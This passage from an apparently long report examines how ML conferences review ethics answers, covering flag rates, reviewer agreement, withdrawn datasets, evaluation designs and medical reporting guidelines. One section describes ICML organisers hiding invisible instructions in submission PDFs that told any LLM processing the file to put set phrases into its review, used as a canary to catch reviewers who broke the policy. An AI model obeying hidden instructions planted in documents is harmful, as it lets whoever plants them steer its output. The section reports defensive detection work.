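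The trial had no comparison group, and participants received a $50 gift card. All 15 said they would recommend the template, but only seven agreed they would use it again. Many found it too long, and one said she would complete it if her team were going to discuss it in a meeting. So guidance and an earlier start seem to help, but they don't solve the problem of incentives.

### Hullman's proposal

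In 2024, Jessica Hullman proposed another way to make the task easier. Authors would cite existing critical research in the related-work section and add their own views only where they saw a gap. Critics of a technology have less reason than its inventors to say as little as possible about its harms, and many have training the inventors lack. Authors also know what to expect if they omit relevant prior work, but not how reviewers judge an impact statement. Hullman noted that people often write the related-work section first, so those who start early might still adjust their project, but she doubted this would happen often.

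Priyanka Nanayakkara, Hullman's co-author on the earlier studies of statements, pointed out that the requirement is based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone uses their work. Hullman partly agreed, since authors know the details better than most critics. But she thought it contradictory to say that identifying harms takes careful thought and then expect people who have never considered harms to describe them well.

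In the Parkinson's example, a search for criticism of health predictions from voice recordings might have led the student to the consent problem she missed, but only if she had looked in the right place. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), which came from the same survey that O'Donovan and colleagues drew on, concludes that AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research. This is a reason to require them to read that research, but also to expect that many would cite it without reading it.

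The commenter who warned Hullman about hurried, copied citations argued that a compulsory citation would do damage, whereas an empty statement only wastes time. He predicted that critics would rush to publish the first critique of each popular method because everyone would then have to cite it, and that better critiques published later would go unnoticed. He said this already happens with some papers in deep learning. He also doubted that impact statements had any effect, and suggested testing this by excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers from including one and comparing the consequences of the two halves a year later.

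Hullman replied that she saw little value in impact statements at present and was not defending them. She expected conferences to keep them, so she wanted to make them less painful for authors. She accepted that compulsory citations could create extra work and an industry around them, but thought the commenter was too pessimistic, partly because she assumed that researchers with low-risk work could still opt out. For risky work, she hoped engineers and ethicists would talk to each other more, but conceded that a rule for all authors might never achieve this.

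Her reply only partly answers the objection. An opt-out would reduce pointless citations, but authors whose work does carry risks would still be in a hurry, and a careless citation matters most in their papers. Reviewers could check whether a cited critique is relevant more easily than they can judge an author's own speculation, but they would have to read that part of the paper, and most authors in the 2020 survey believed that reviewers paid no attention to it.

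## How conferences check ethics answers and what penalties follow

Conferences have two ways to check what authors write about the impact of their work. Ordinary reviewers can consider a paper's discussion of harm when they score it, and they can flag a worrying paper for the conference's ethics review.

### A paper's route through NeurIPS ethics review

Suppose the invented team submits a paper on its Parkinson's model to NeurIPS. A technical reviewer notices that the voice recordings came from a video-sharing site, ticks the ethics box on the review form and selects privacy as the concern. The area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviews for a batch of papers, could also flag the paper.

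*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. An algorithm matched them with flagged papers by expertise, and the plan was for two to read each paper. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers confirm or reject the flagged concern, look for others, and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though authors don't have to eliminate it.

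Authors can read and reply to the ethics reviews. By then they have also seen their technical scores, so they know roughly how likely the paper is to be accepted. The area chair considers both kinds of review. Under the NeurIPS 2026 rules, ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is.

NeurIPS piloted its ethics review in 2020. In 2021 it began assigning ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. The organisers added a separate track for datasets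 and benchmarks to the ethics review late. Reviewers flagged ten papers in that track, and the conference rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The lower rate doesn't show that ethical problems hurt a paper's chances, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results.

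### How many papers reviewers flag

NeurIPS also published figures for the next two years, but its two totals for 2022 differ. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 500 flagged papers across both tracks. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) put the 2022 total at 474, with fewer papers in the main track and more in the datasets track than in the first count. Neither account explains the difference.

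| Year | Flagged in main track | Flagged in datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 (2.9%) | 10 |
| 2022, first count | 419 (4.0%) | 81 (18.1%) |
| 2022, later count | 362 (3.5%) | 112 (25.1%) |
| 2023 | 395 (3.2%) | 107 (11.0%) |

The percentages for the first 2022 count use the submission totals that NeurIPS gave a year later.

Many flags were mistakes. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without selecting any area of concern. The ethics chairs read them all and found no apparent problem in 103, about a quarter of all main-track flags. In the datasets track, they confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They considered four of these severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the final decision to the track's chairs.

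The flag rate fell in 2023, after the chairs changed the form so that main-track reviewers had to select at least one area. That change alone would have removed some of the careless flags of 2022, though the chairs were heartened by the fall and took it as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The new requirement could also explain part of a rise the chairs noted in flags for discrimination and bias, from 47 papers to 122, because reviewers could no longer leave the area blank or answer "I don't know".

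NeurIPS appears to have published no flag counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The NeurIPS programme chairs do not mention ethics review in their long account of the 2025 review process. If reviewers had flagged main-track papers at the 2023 rate, the 21,575 submissions of 2025 would have produced about 690 flags. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026, or one for every 440 papers. NeurIPS had one for every 34 in 2023. Missing figures also make planning harder. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), its ethics chairs asked conferences to share statistics so that they could estimate how many reviewers to recruit.

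### Whether two committees flag the same papers

In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees to see how often they would reach the same decision. The experiment also showed whether the committees flagged the same papers for ethics review.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 |

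Of 882 papers, the first committees flagged 23 and the second committees flagged 22, but only three papers were in both groups. Random flagging would produce an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) and an overlap of three or more about 2% of the time, so the flags were probably not random. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about one time in seven.

The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, but that figure is misleading because nearly all of those were papers that neither committee flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Because each committee flagged so few papers, they would have agreed on 95.03% by chance alone. Observed agreement was 95.58% to two decimal places, so kappa is (95.58 − 95.03) / (100 − 95.03), or about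 0.11. This estimate is rough because there were so few flags. If the committees' flags had overlapped on one more paper, kappa would have been 0.16, and with one fewer it would have been 0.07.

Mistaken flags explain only part of the disagreement. In 2021, both reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers that received two ethics reviews. Suppose a third of the flags in the experiment were also mistaken, but all three shared flags were correct. Each committee would then have raised about 15 correct flags, and would still have missed about four in five of the papers that the other correctly flagged.

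Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched submissions for terms related to surveillance and to generating faces or voices, and found other papers that needed an ethics review but that nobody had flagged. They also searched for datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically, and the 2022 chairs searched for similar topics.

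Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often than the committees did. When two of them read the same paper, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical issue about 26% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.5. The comparison is rough, because these papers had already been flagged and kappa tends to be low for rare events. But it suggests that the process is weakest at the first step, where technical reviewers decide which papers the ethics reviewers see.

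Ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether authors had acknowledged the issues, but their answers are hard to interpret. For 82% of papers, at least one ethics reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. Both reviewers had found no issue in about 35% of papers, so at least one paper in six must fall into both groups. Some reviewers seem to have faulted authors for not acknowledging a problem that neither reviewer thought existed.

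The checklist did not save ethics reviewers much work. The organisers had not required reviewers to read papers in full, but reviewers found it hard to judge whether authors had reflected properly without a full reading. Bengio and colleagues report that the section references on the checklist "were not enough" for this.

### What ethics reviewers asked authors to do

Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. These included every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review, plus a few rejected papers whose authors chose to publish their reviews. The reviews of 215 other rejected papers are private and may contain tougher requests.

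Ethics reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in two thirds of the reviews (64) and removing something in only six. In about half of the reviews (49), they asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and in about a quarter (26), they asked authors to reduce possible harm. Even the requests to reduce harm were often for more text, such as advice to other researchers on choosing datasets and sharing models. One ethics reviewer wrote that the authors "do not have to 'fix'" two concerns but should be able to discuss them.

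Some requests went further. One ethics reviewer recommended removing experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, or replacing them with something less fraught. Another noticed that authors who used data from monkeys had answered "not applicable" to the checklist question about IRB approval, and asked for details of the approved procedures. This is a rare documented case of someone checking a checklist answer against the paper and objecting.

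Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews. When ethics reviewers had made suggestions, the authors who replied were always open to at least some of them, though several also defended their work. One team agreed to replace a withdrawn image dataset, which would change the research itself, but most of the promises Liu and colleagues quote were to expand a discussion. Across all flagged papers, including those with private reviews, authors replied to only 31% of ethics reviews. Authors whose papers were heading for rejection probably had less reason to reply.

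NeurIPS checked only conditionally accepted papers to see whether authors had followed the recommendations. About 42 flagged papers were accepted in 2021, roughly 34 of them unconditionally, and the conference relied on those papers' authors to keep any promises they had made. Two ethics reviewers might ask the invented team for a paragraph on consent. The team would promise to write it, and nobody would check whether they had, let alone whether they had restricted access to the model.

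### Why NeurIPS chose to educate and not to police

Bengio and colleagues describe the 2021 ethics review process as "educational, not prohibitive" and say they aimed to prompt reflection. The organisers thought all authors could benefit from expert feedback and use it in later versions of their work, so they assigned ethics reviewers even to papers that would probably be rejected anyway. This required recruiting many more reviewers.

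Luccioni and colleagues (2022) added that laws and ethical standards differ between countries and that some researchers have no IRB to approve their work. They therefore preferred to establish norms and educate people about possible harms "rather than to impose penalties on authors". NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* similarly describe education and disclosure as a large part of the goal, and reserve rejection for gross violations. NeurIPS (2026) still tells prospective ethics reviewers that the process is not disciplinary or punitive. It says that when it rejected papers on ethical grounds in the past, it gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

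The consistency experiment strengthens the case for leniency. If conferences usually rejected flagged papers, they would be punishing authors largely for being assigned a committee that happened to notice a problem. Stricter penalties would be hard to defend until reviewers agreed more about which papers to flag.

But inconsistent flagging also weakens the educational argument, since authors whose papers nobody flags receive no expert feedback. In 2021, 97% of submissions went unflagged. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors of flagged papers said the ethics reviews had helped them and significantly improved their papers. They don't say how many, or whether any of those authors approached their next project differently.

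### What happens to authors who answer badly

NeurIPS can easily enforce its rule against missing checklists, because anyone can see whether a paper includes one, but it has no comparable routine for false answers. Its penalties for breaching the Code of Ethics include withdrawing a paper's publication status, informing the authors' institutions and barring the authors from future conferences. These could in principle apply to a team that falsely stated on the checklist that its research conformed to the code, but the chairs' account of 2023, the code's first year, mentions no such case.

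NeurIPS gives reviewers mixed guidance on how much a paper's treatment of harm should affect its score. In the 2026 handbook, the organisers advise reviewers to reward openness about harm and to consider whether a paper adequately addresses negative effects on society. However, the six-point scale for the overall score lists a paper with "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a strong reject, the lowest score. A reviewer who followed the scale literally could therefore hurt a paper's chances of acceptance more than an ethics reviewer, who can only advise. There appears to be no published analysis of how often reviewers lower a score for this reason.

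ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the Responsible NLP checklist and described it as "intended to inform and educate". ACL Rolling Review has since made its written rules stricter, but it appears to have published no count of papers desk-rejected for misleading answers. Its guide for authors gives fabricated citations and neglected reviewing duties as common reasons for desk rejection, and does not include false checklist answers among its examples.

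The service now also gives authors 48 hours after the submission deadline to finish the checklist, on a separate form where they can skip sections that don't apply. This should reduce contradictory answers like those from EMNLP 2025, but if an author wrongly skips the section on human participants, the answers will still look consistent.

A false answer is unlikely to reach an ethics reviewer. ACL advises people who assess papers for ethical issues to start from the checklist. But Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) explain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that an incomplete or incorrect checklist does not by itself justify a full ethics review at ACL Rolling Review. A reviewer should report it to the editor handling the paper. Missing consent does not automatically justify a full review either, because a reviewer who has identified the problem can ask the authors to address it.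 Alikhani and Prabhakaran introduced these rules partly because reviewers were flagging too many papers, a "huge majority" of them without any justification. The rules save specialists' time, but they leave false answers to the reviewers who, according to Jinnath and Zhao, have no time to follow up the references.

Authors therefore risk little by falsely answering "yes". An honest "no" is also fairly safe, but it draws attention to what is missing and requires an explanation. A "yes" needs only a section number, and it causes a problem only if someone looks up the section and objects.

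### ICML's 497 desk rejections

Conferences do impose harsh penalties for some breaches. In 2025, NeurIPS reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. EMNLP 2025 desk-rejected papers by highly irresponsible reviewers and did not let co-authors save a paper by removing the reviewer from the author list.

The largest case came in 2026, when ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because reviewers had broken a rule on using large language models (LLMs). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the organisers caught them in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. ICML had a strict policy, which banned reviewers from using LLMs at any stage, and a permissive one, which let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their writing but not to judge the paper. The organisers asked reviewers which policy they preferred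 and did not assign the strict one to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one.

The organisers then hid instructions in the PDFs of submissions, telling any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The instructions were invisible to people reading the PDF in the usual way. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write a given pair by chance. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the conference.

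ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke the strict policy. ICML requires many authors to review other papers in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on behalf of a paper still under consideration. ICML rejected those papers, including some that already had a full set of reviews. The organisers also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had matched.

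### What made the ICML rule enforceable

ICML's organisers only had to establish whether a reviewer had used an LLM, and they stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. But deciding whether a paper discusses its risks adequately takes judgement, and NeurIPS ethics reviewers disagreed on a quarter of the papers they read in pairs. The ICML reviewers had also explicitly agreed to the strict policy, so they could not easily argue that they followed different norms. Authors from different countries might make that argument about consent or copyright.

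The organisers also created their own evidence. They controlled the PDFs, so they could alter them in a way that made a breach leave a trace in the review. Authors usually hold the evidence for an ethics answer. A conference cannot tell from the Parkinson's paper, for example, what the speakers agreed to when they uploaded their videos. Software also did the first search at ICML, so people only had to look at the matches. A language model could do a similar first check on some checklist answers, but the assistant that Goldberg and colleagues tested at NeurIPS 2024 was open only to authors.

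ICML could punish reviewers because they had papers they wanted to publish. Everyone who fills in a checklist also has a paper they want to publish, so conferences could threaten authors who give false answers with the same punishment if they had equally good evidence.

Even so, ICML probably caught only a small share of the breaches. The hidden text worked mainly on people who gave the whole PDF to an LLM and copied the output. The phrases appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the strict policy. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded reviewers ICML had already caught, 22.5% of respondents under that policy admitted to using an LLM. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of reviews and the other is a share of people who chose to answer a survey, but the gap is large.

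The policy changed how people reviewed. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned one of the two policies to some of the reviewers who were willing to accept either, then ran a sample of their reviews through software that detects AI-written text. The software classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35% under the permissive one. It makes mistakes, but random assignment makes the policy the likely cause of the difference. The experiment can't show whether reviewers complied because they feared punishment or because they were willing to follow a rule, since the hidden text was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It also tested a simple ban on a tool, which is easier to obey than a request to think about harm.

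ICML's organisers said the penalties were needed to protect trust in peer review, and they could act because the breaches were easy to prove. The severity of the penalties does not mean that the breaches did more damage than ethical problems in papers. In the same experiment, acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies.

Conferences could verify some ethics answers, such as a claim of IRB approval, by asking for the document that should support them. Reviewers can't ask for it at submission without learning who the authors are, and ACL Rolling Review tells authors not to name the institution that approved their study. Organisers could request it after acceptance, when anonymity no longer matters. Ethics chairs would then have to stay involved after the decision, and in 2024 ACL's ethics chairs were still asking conferences to tell them which papers had been accepted.

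## Whether the research itself changed, and how that could be measured

ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, even rejected ones, so outsiders can see what authors did with a project after a reviewer objected to it. Nishi and colleagues used these records to look for changes in conduct. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethics review, of which 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. They searched a database of scholarly papers for later versions of these 1,857, read each likely match, and found 446 projects that had reappeared publicly. They then compared the two versions of each paper to see how the authors had dealt with the flagged concern.

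| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as more discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent, oversight or release | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

In 76 cases (17%), the research itself looked different. Some authors had removed identifying details from their data or restricted access to it, and others had added safety tests or obtained consent.

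The 17% could overstate what the flags achieved. Projects often change between submissions, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged resubmissions. Some authors may have described a precaution they had taken from the start. The figure could also be too low, because a team that dropped its project after a flag would have no second version to find. If ICLR reviewers flag papers by mistake as often as NeurIPS reviewers did, leaving the research unchanged was sometimes the right response.

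A reviewer's flag puts more pressure on authors than a checklist does, because the reviewer has objected to something specific. If only about one team in six visibly changes its research after a flag, a general question on a form probably leads to fewer changes, though authors can read the form before they start work.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

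Conferences have more influence over papers they want to accept. Prunkl and colleagues report that in the 2020 NeurIPS pilot, the organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset is a change in conduct, but Prunkl and colleagues don't say how many of the seven had to remove one.

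In 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged NeurIPS submissions, compared with 20% of all submissions. The difference is weak evidence that flags made anyone abandon a project, because authors often withdraw after poor technical reviews.

### Datasets that survive their withdrawal

Papers usually name their data, so researchers' choice of dataset is easier to observe than most of their conduct. In late 2021, NeurIPS organisers ran a keyword search and found submissions that used withdrawn datasets and that no reviewer had flagged. Bengio and colleagues list three of these datasets: DukeMTMC, for tracking people across several cameras; MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces taken from the internet; and Tiny Images, which contained slurs and offensive pictures. This was the first year of the combined checklist, so the checklist had not ended the use of withdrawn datasets. Bengio and colleagues don't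 say how many papers used them, so nobody can tell whether the practice had become rarer.

Elsewhere, the use of withdrawn datasets was common. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or a third face dataset, or a derivative of one. The creators of the first two withdrew them in April 2019, but in a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers published in 2020. That implies roughly 365 and 270 uses in all, and they consider their counts lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. Some of the teams had presumably begun work before the withdrawal.

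Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions of the original images. At least 116 of them used the derivatives. The papers had appeared at leading conferences such as CVPR and AAAI. The centre called the removal of DukeMTMC "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

Creators who withdrew a dataset often did not tell people to stop using it. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed. Three had vanished from their websites without explanation, and only the Tiny Images team had asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone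 uploaded the dataset to a file-sharing site. Another of the six consisted of links to YouTube videos by transgender people who had not consented to its collection. The invented Parkinson's team took its recordings in much the same way.

A researcher could therefore use withdrawn data without knowing it, and a checklist question about ethics would not help unless it named the dataset. Others used such data knowingly. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) acknowledges that Microsoft had taken MS-Celeb-1M down, then uses a derived version to test realistically how being in the training data affects whether a system can identify someone. The researchers wanted to inform the debate about collecting such data. A simple count of papers that use withdrawn datasets would treat this one like any other.

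*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for machine learning systems that used withdrawn datasets and found none. But the search used the datasets' original names, so it could easily have missed derivatives and models already trained on the data. Peng and colleagues had already found 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still describes the use of withdrawn datasets in peer-reviewed papers as "not uncommon".

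Data can also cause harm for years before anyone withdraws it. NudeNet, a dataset used to train nudity detectors, had been online since June 2019 when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, that it contained nearly 680 images the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet or a model trained on it. The centre checked 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the model. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) analysed 153 computer science papers and found that researchers regularly collected nude images without consent, and that some published them with the faces visible.

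This evidence shows that serious problems with data persisted, but not whether checklists reduced them. The best counts cover 2020, when the NeurIPS requirement was new, and include many papers from other conferences. In 2022, NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets to its ethics guidelines. Comparing how many papers used those datasets or their derivatives before and after that change would be a better test, but no such count appears to have been published.

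### Whether NeurIPS inspired other review schemes

A conference could also change what researchers do indirectly, by prompting universities and companies to review projects earlier. The 2022 NeurIPS ethics chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched ethics review efforts, "citing the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus". They gave no references, and there is little support for the claim in the institutions' own accounts.

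According to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*, the company formed its ethics review programme in 2013 and registered its IRB in 2017, years before NeurIPS asked for impact statements. The chairs may have had a newer Microsoft programme in mind, but they didn't name one.

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's internal review committee. It credits the company's own operating principles with helping to define the release and does not mention NeurIPS. It does report a change in conduct. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's least certain predictions of protein structures, but outside experts persuaded the team to publish them with clear confidence scores. The team consulted more than 30 experts before the release.

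Stanford's board, which reviews AI grant proposals before the university releases the money, has the clearest connection to NeurIPS. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) call conference requirements "worthwhile" but object that conferences enforce them only at the end of the research. They name Microsoft's programme as an inspiration. NeurIPS may have influenced them mainly by showing what a requirement misses when it comes so late.

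Private influence is also possible, since people at these institutions attend and organise NeurIPS. It would be hard to verify at companies, because many corporate review committees don't publish their processes or decisions, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) found. The institute also recommended that research ethics committees ask for societal impact statements, and mentioned the conferences' experiments with them. This is better evidence that the idea spread, though it doesn't show that any committee followed the recommendation.

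### Why topic trends prove little

If researchers took the questions about harm seriously, more of them might choose to study safety. In 2026 a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The three conferences had similar shares of safety papers even though they asked authors different questions. The shares rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, around the time ICML adopted its impact statement. NeurIPS followed much the same path despite having dropped its own statement three years earlier, so the timing at ICML is not enough to credit the statement. Large language models came into wide use in those years, which would have drawn researchers to safety with or without a form. Funding may have helped,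 but most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Of the safety papers whose text was available, 5 of 9 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

A fall in the share of papers on fairness would be as ambiguous as a rise. If a conference doubled in size because many more people worked on video generation, that share could halve without any researcher leaving the subject. Counts of accepted papers also leave out topics that researchers considered and dropped. And they don't measure how carefully researchers work, since a team can publish safety research, such as a study of a model's inner workings, and still release personal data with the paper.

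### Comparing conferences before and after a rule

No published study appears to compare how researchers handled ethics and risk before and after conferences adopted a checklist. The code audits come closest, but they concern reproducibility.

Economists often study a new rule with a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure the change in a group subject to the rule and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that wasn't. If one conference adopted a checklist and another didn't, judges could record the share of papers at each whose authors built a safeguard against misuse, and the comparison would use the change in that share.

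| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference with the new checklist | 2.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 points |
| Conference without it | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |

The use of safeguards rose by 3.0 percentage points at the conference with the checklist. It also rose by 1.5 points at the other conference, presumably for reasons that affected the whole field, so the checklist's estimated effect is 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 points.

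The estimate combines four measurements, each with its own sampling error. Even if the judges read 2,000 papers per conference in each period, or 8,000 in total, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 3.1 points, which would not quite rule out an effect of zero.

The method also assumes that without the checklist, both conferences would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the conferences changed in parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. If the conference with the checklist also recruited stricter reviewers that year, the estimate would include their effect. Comparing several conferences that adopted checklists in different years would make the estimate less sensitive to such coincidences.

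Researchers could estimate the effect of the NeurIPS requirement by measuring how papers at NeurIPS and ICML changed between 2018 and 2022, then subtracting the ICML change from the NeurIPS change. These years suit the comparison because NeurIPS introduced its requirement in 2020 and ICML issued similar guidelines only in 2023. However, NeurIPS changed its rules in 2021, so the result would reflect a mixture of two requirements. Many researchers also submit to both conferences. If the requirement made them more careful, their ICML papers would improve too, and the subtraction would hide part of the effect. If authors who disliked the requirement took their riskier papers to ICML, NeurIPS papers would look better even though nobody had changed how they worked.

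### A randomised trial of checklist versions

A conference could avoid most of these problems by assigning different forms at random. Half the authors would receive the current checklist, and the other half would receive a version with narrower questions, such as who could misuse the model and what the team has done to prevent it. The two groups would then be similar in topic, skill and concern about ethics. This is practical, since NeurIPS has already sent 882 papers to two committees, ICML has randomly assigned rules to reviewers, and medical journals have run randomised trials of reporting checklists.

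The number of papers the trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. Of the NeurIPS 2021 impact statements that Liu and colleagues analysed closely, 2.2% described a safeguard the authors had already carried out.

 Suppose the organisers want to detect a doubling to 4.4%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of papers per group is then approximately

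n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. With 0.022 and 0.044, this gives 7.85 × 0.0636 / 0.000484, or about 1,030 papers per group. The organisers would expect about 23 papers with a safeguard in one group and 45 in the other. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so a large conference could easily run this trial.

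Less favourable assumptions raise the number quickly.

| Assumption | Current form | New form | Papers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards double | 2.2% | 4.4% | 1,030 |
| Safeguards rise by half | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3,470 |
| Safeguards double from a lower starting point | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3,320 |
| A quarter of the first group respond as if they had the new form | 2.75% | 4.4% | 1,980 |
| Judges wrongly credit 2% of papers without a safeguard | 4.2% | 6.3% | 1,670 |

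The lower starting point matters because the 2.2% applies only to papers with an impact statement. Across all papers accepted that year, the share was probably closer to 0.7%. A trial with 3,320 papers per group would need more papers than NeurIPS accepted in 2025, but less than a third of the 21,575 it received. Including rejected papers would also be better because the form could affect which papers reviewers accept.

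Spillover between the groups would make the new form look less effective than it is. Many researchers submit several papers, and colleagues talk, so an author given the current form might also see the new questions. Organisers could reduce this by giving everyone in a laboratory the same version, although collaboration between laboratories would still allow some spillover. This would require a larger trial, because papers from one laboratory tend to resemble one another and each adds less information. With five papers per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many papers, or about 1,440 per group.

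The trial would also need careful timing, because authors can change little by the time they submit. The organisers could send the two versions to laboratories months before the deadline, or follow both groups through to their next papers. Even then, the trial would compare one form with another. To measure the effect of having any form, the organisers would have to excuse a random group from it, and most of those authors would already have seen the questions in earlier years.

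Organisers would have to remove the checklist from each paper so that the judges do not know which form the author received. Two people could judge every paper independently, and a third could settle disagreements. They could use categories like those of Nishi and colleagues to separate new wording from new methods or procedures. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often disagreed, so the judges would need narrower questions, such as whether a team restricted access to its model rather than whether it acted responsibly.

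The organisers would also have to look beyond the paper, because a form that asks about safeguards could lead authors to mention precautions they would have taken anyway. The share of papers describing a safeguard could then double with no change in conduct. A judge could try to download the Parkinson's model and see whether the site requires an agreement first. But if the team had discarded a dataset without reporting it, there would be nothing public to check. The organisers would have to ask authors in both groups the same questions about abandoned plans, and request dated project records from a random sample of them to check the answers.

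## What journals learned from reporting guidelines in medicine

No AI conference appears to have run such a trial, but medical journals have run several simpler ones. The journals randomly assigned papers to different editorial treatment, such as a request for a completed checklist or a reminder to reviewers. Trained readers then judged how fully each paper described its methods. These trials measured how well papers followed a reporting guideline, not how researchers conducted their studies, because the studies were already finished.

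### What the guidelines contain and how readers score a paper

CONSORT applies to randomised trials, in which chance decides which participants receive which treatment. Researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996 because many trial reports left out details that readers needed to judge the results. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which has 30 items and a diagram for showing how many people entered and left the trial. New items include data sharing and authors' conflicts of interest. The guideline covers what to report, not how to run a trial, though its developers hope it will also remind researchers of important issues while they plan one.

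An expert group published ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments, in 2010. It has 20 main items, including how the researchers housed the animals and how they decided how many to use.

Many items in both guidelines are about precautions against bias. One is allocation concealment, which means hiding the next treatment assignment from the staff who enrol patients so they can't steer sicker people into one group. Under CONSORT, authors should describe how they did this, for example with "sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed containers".

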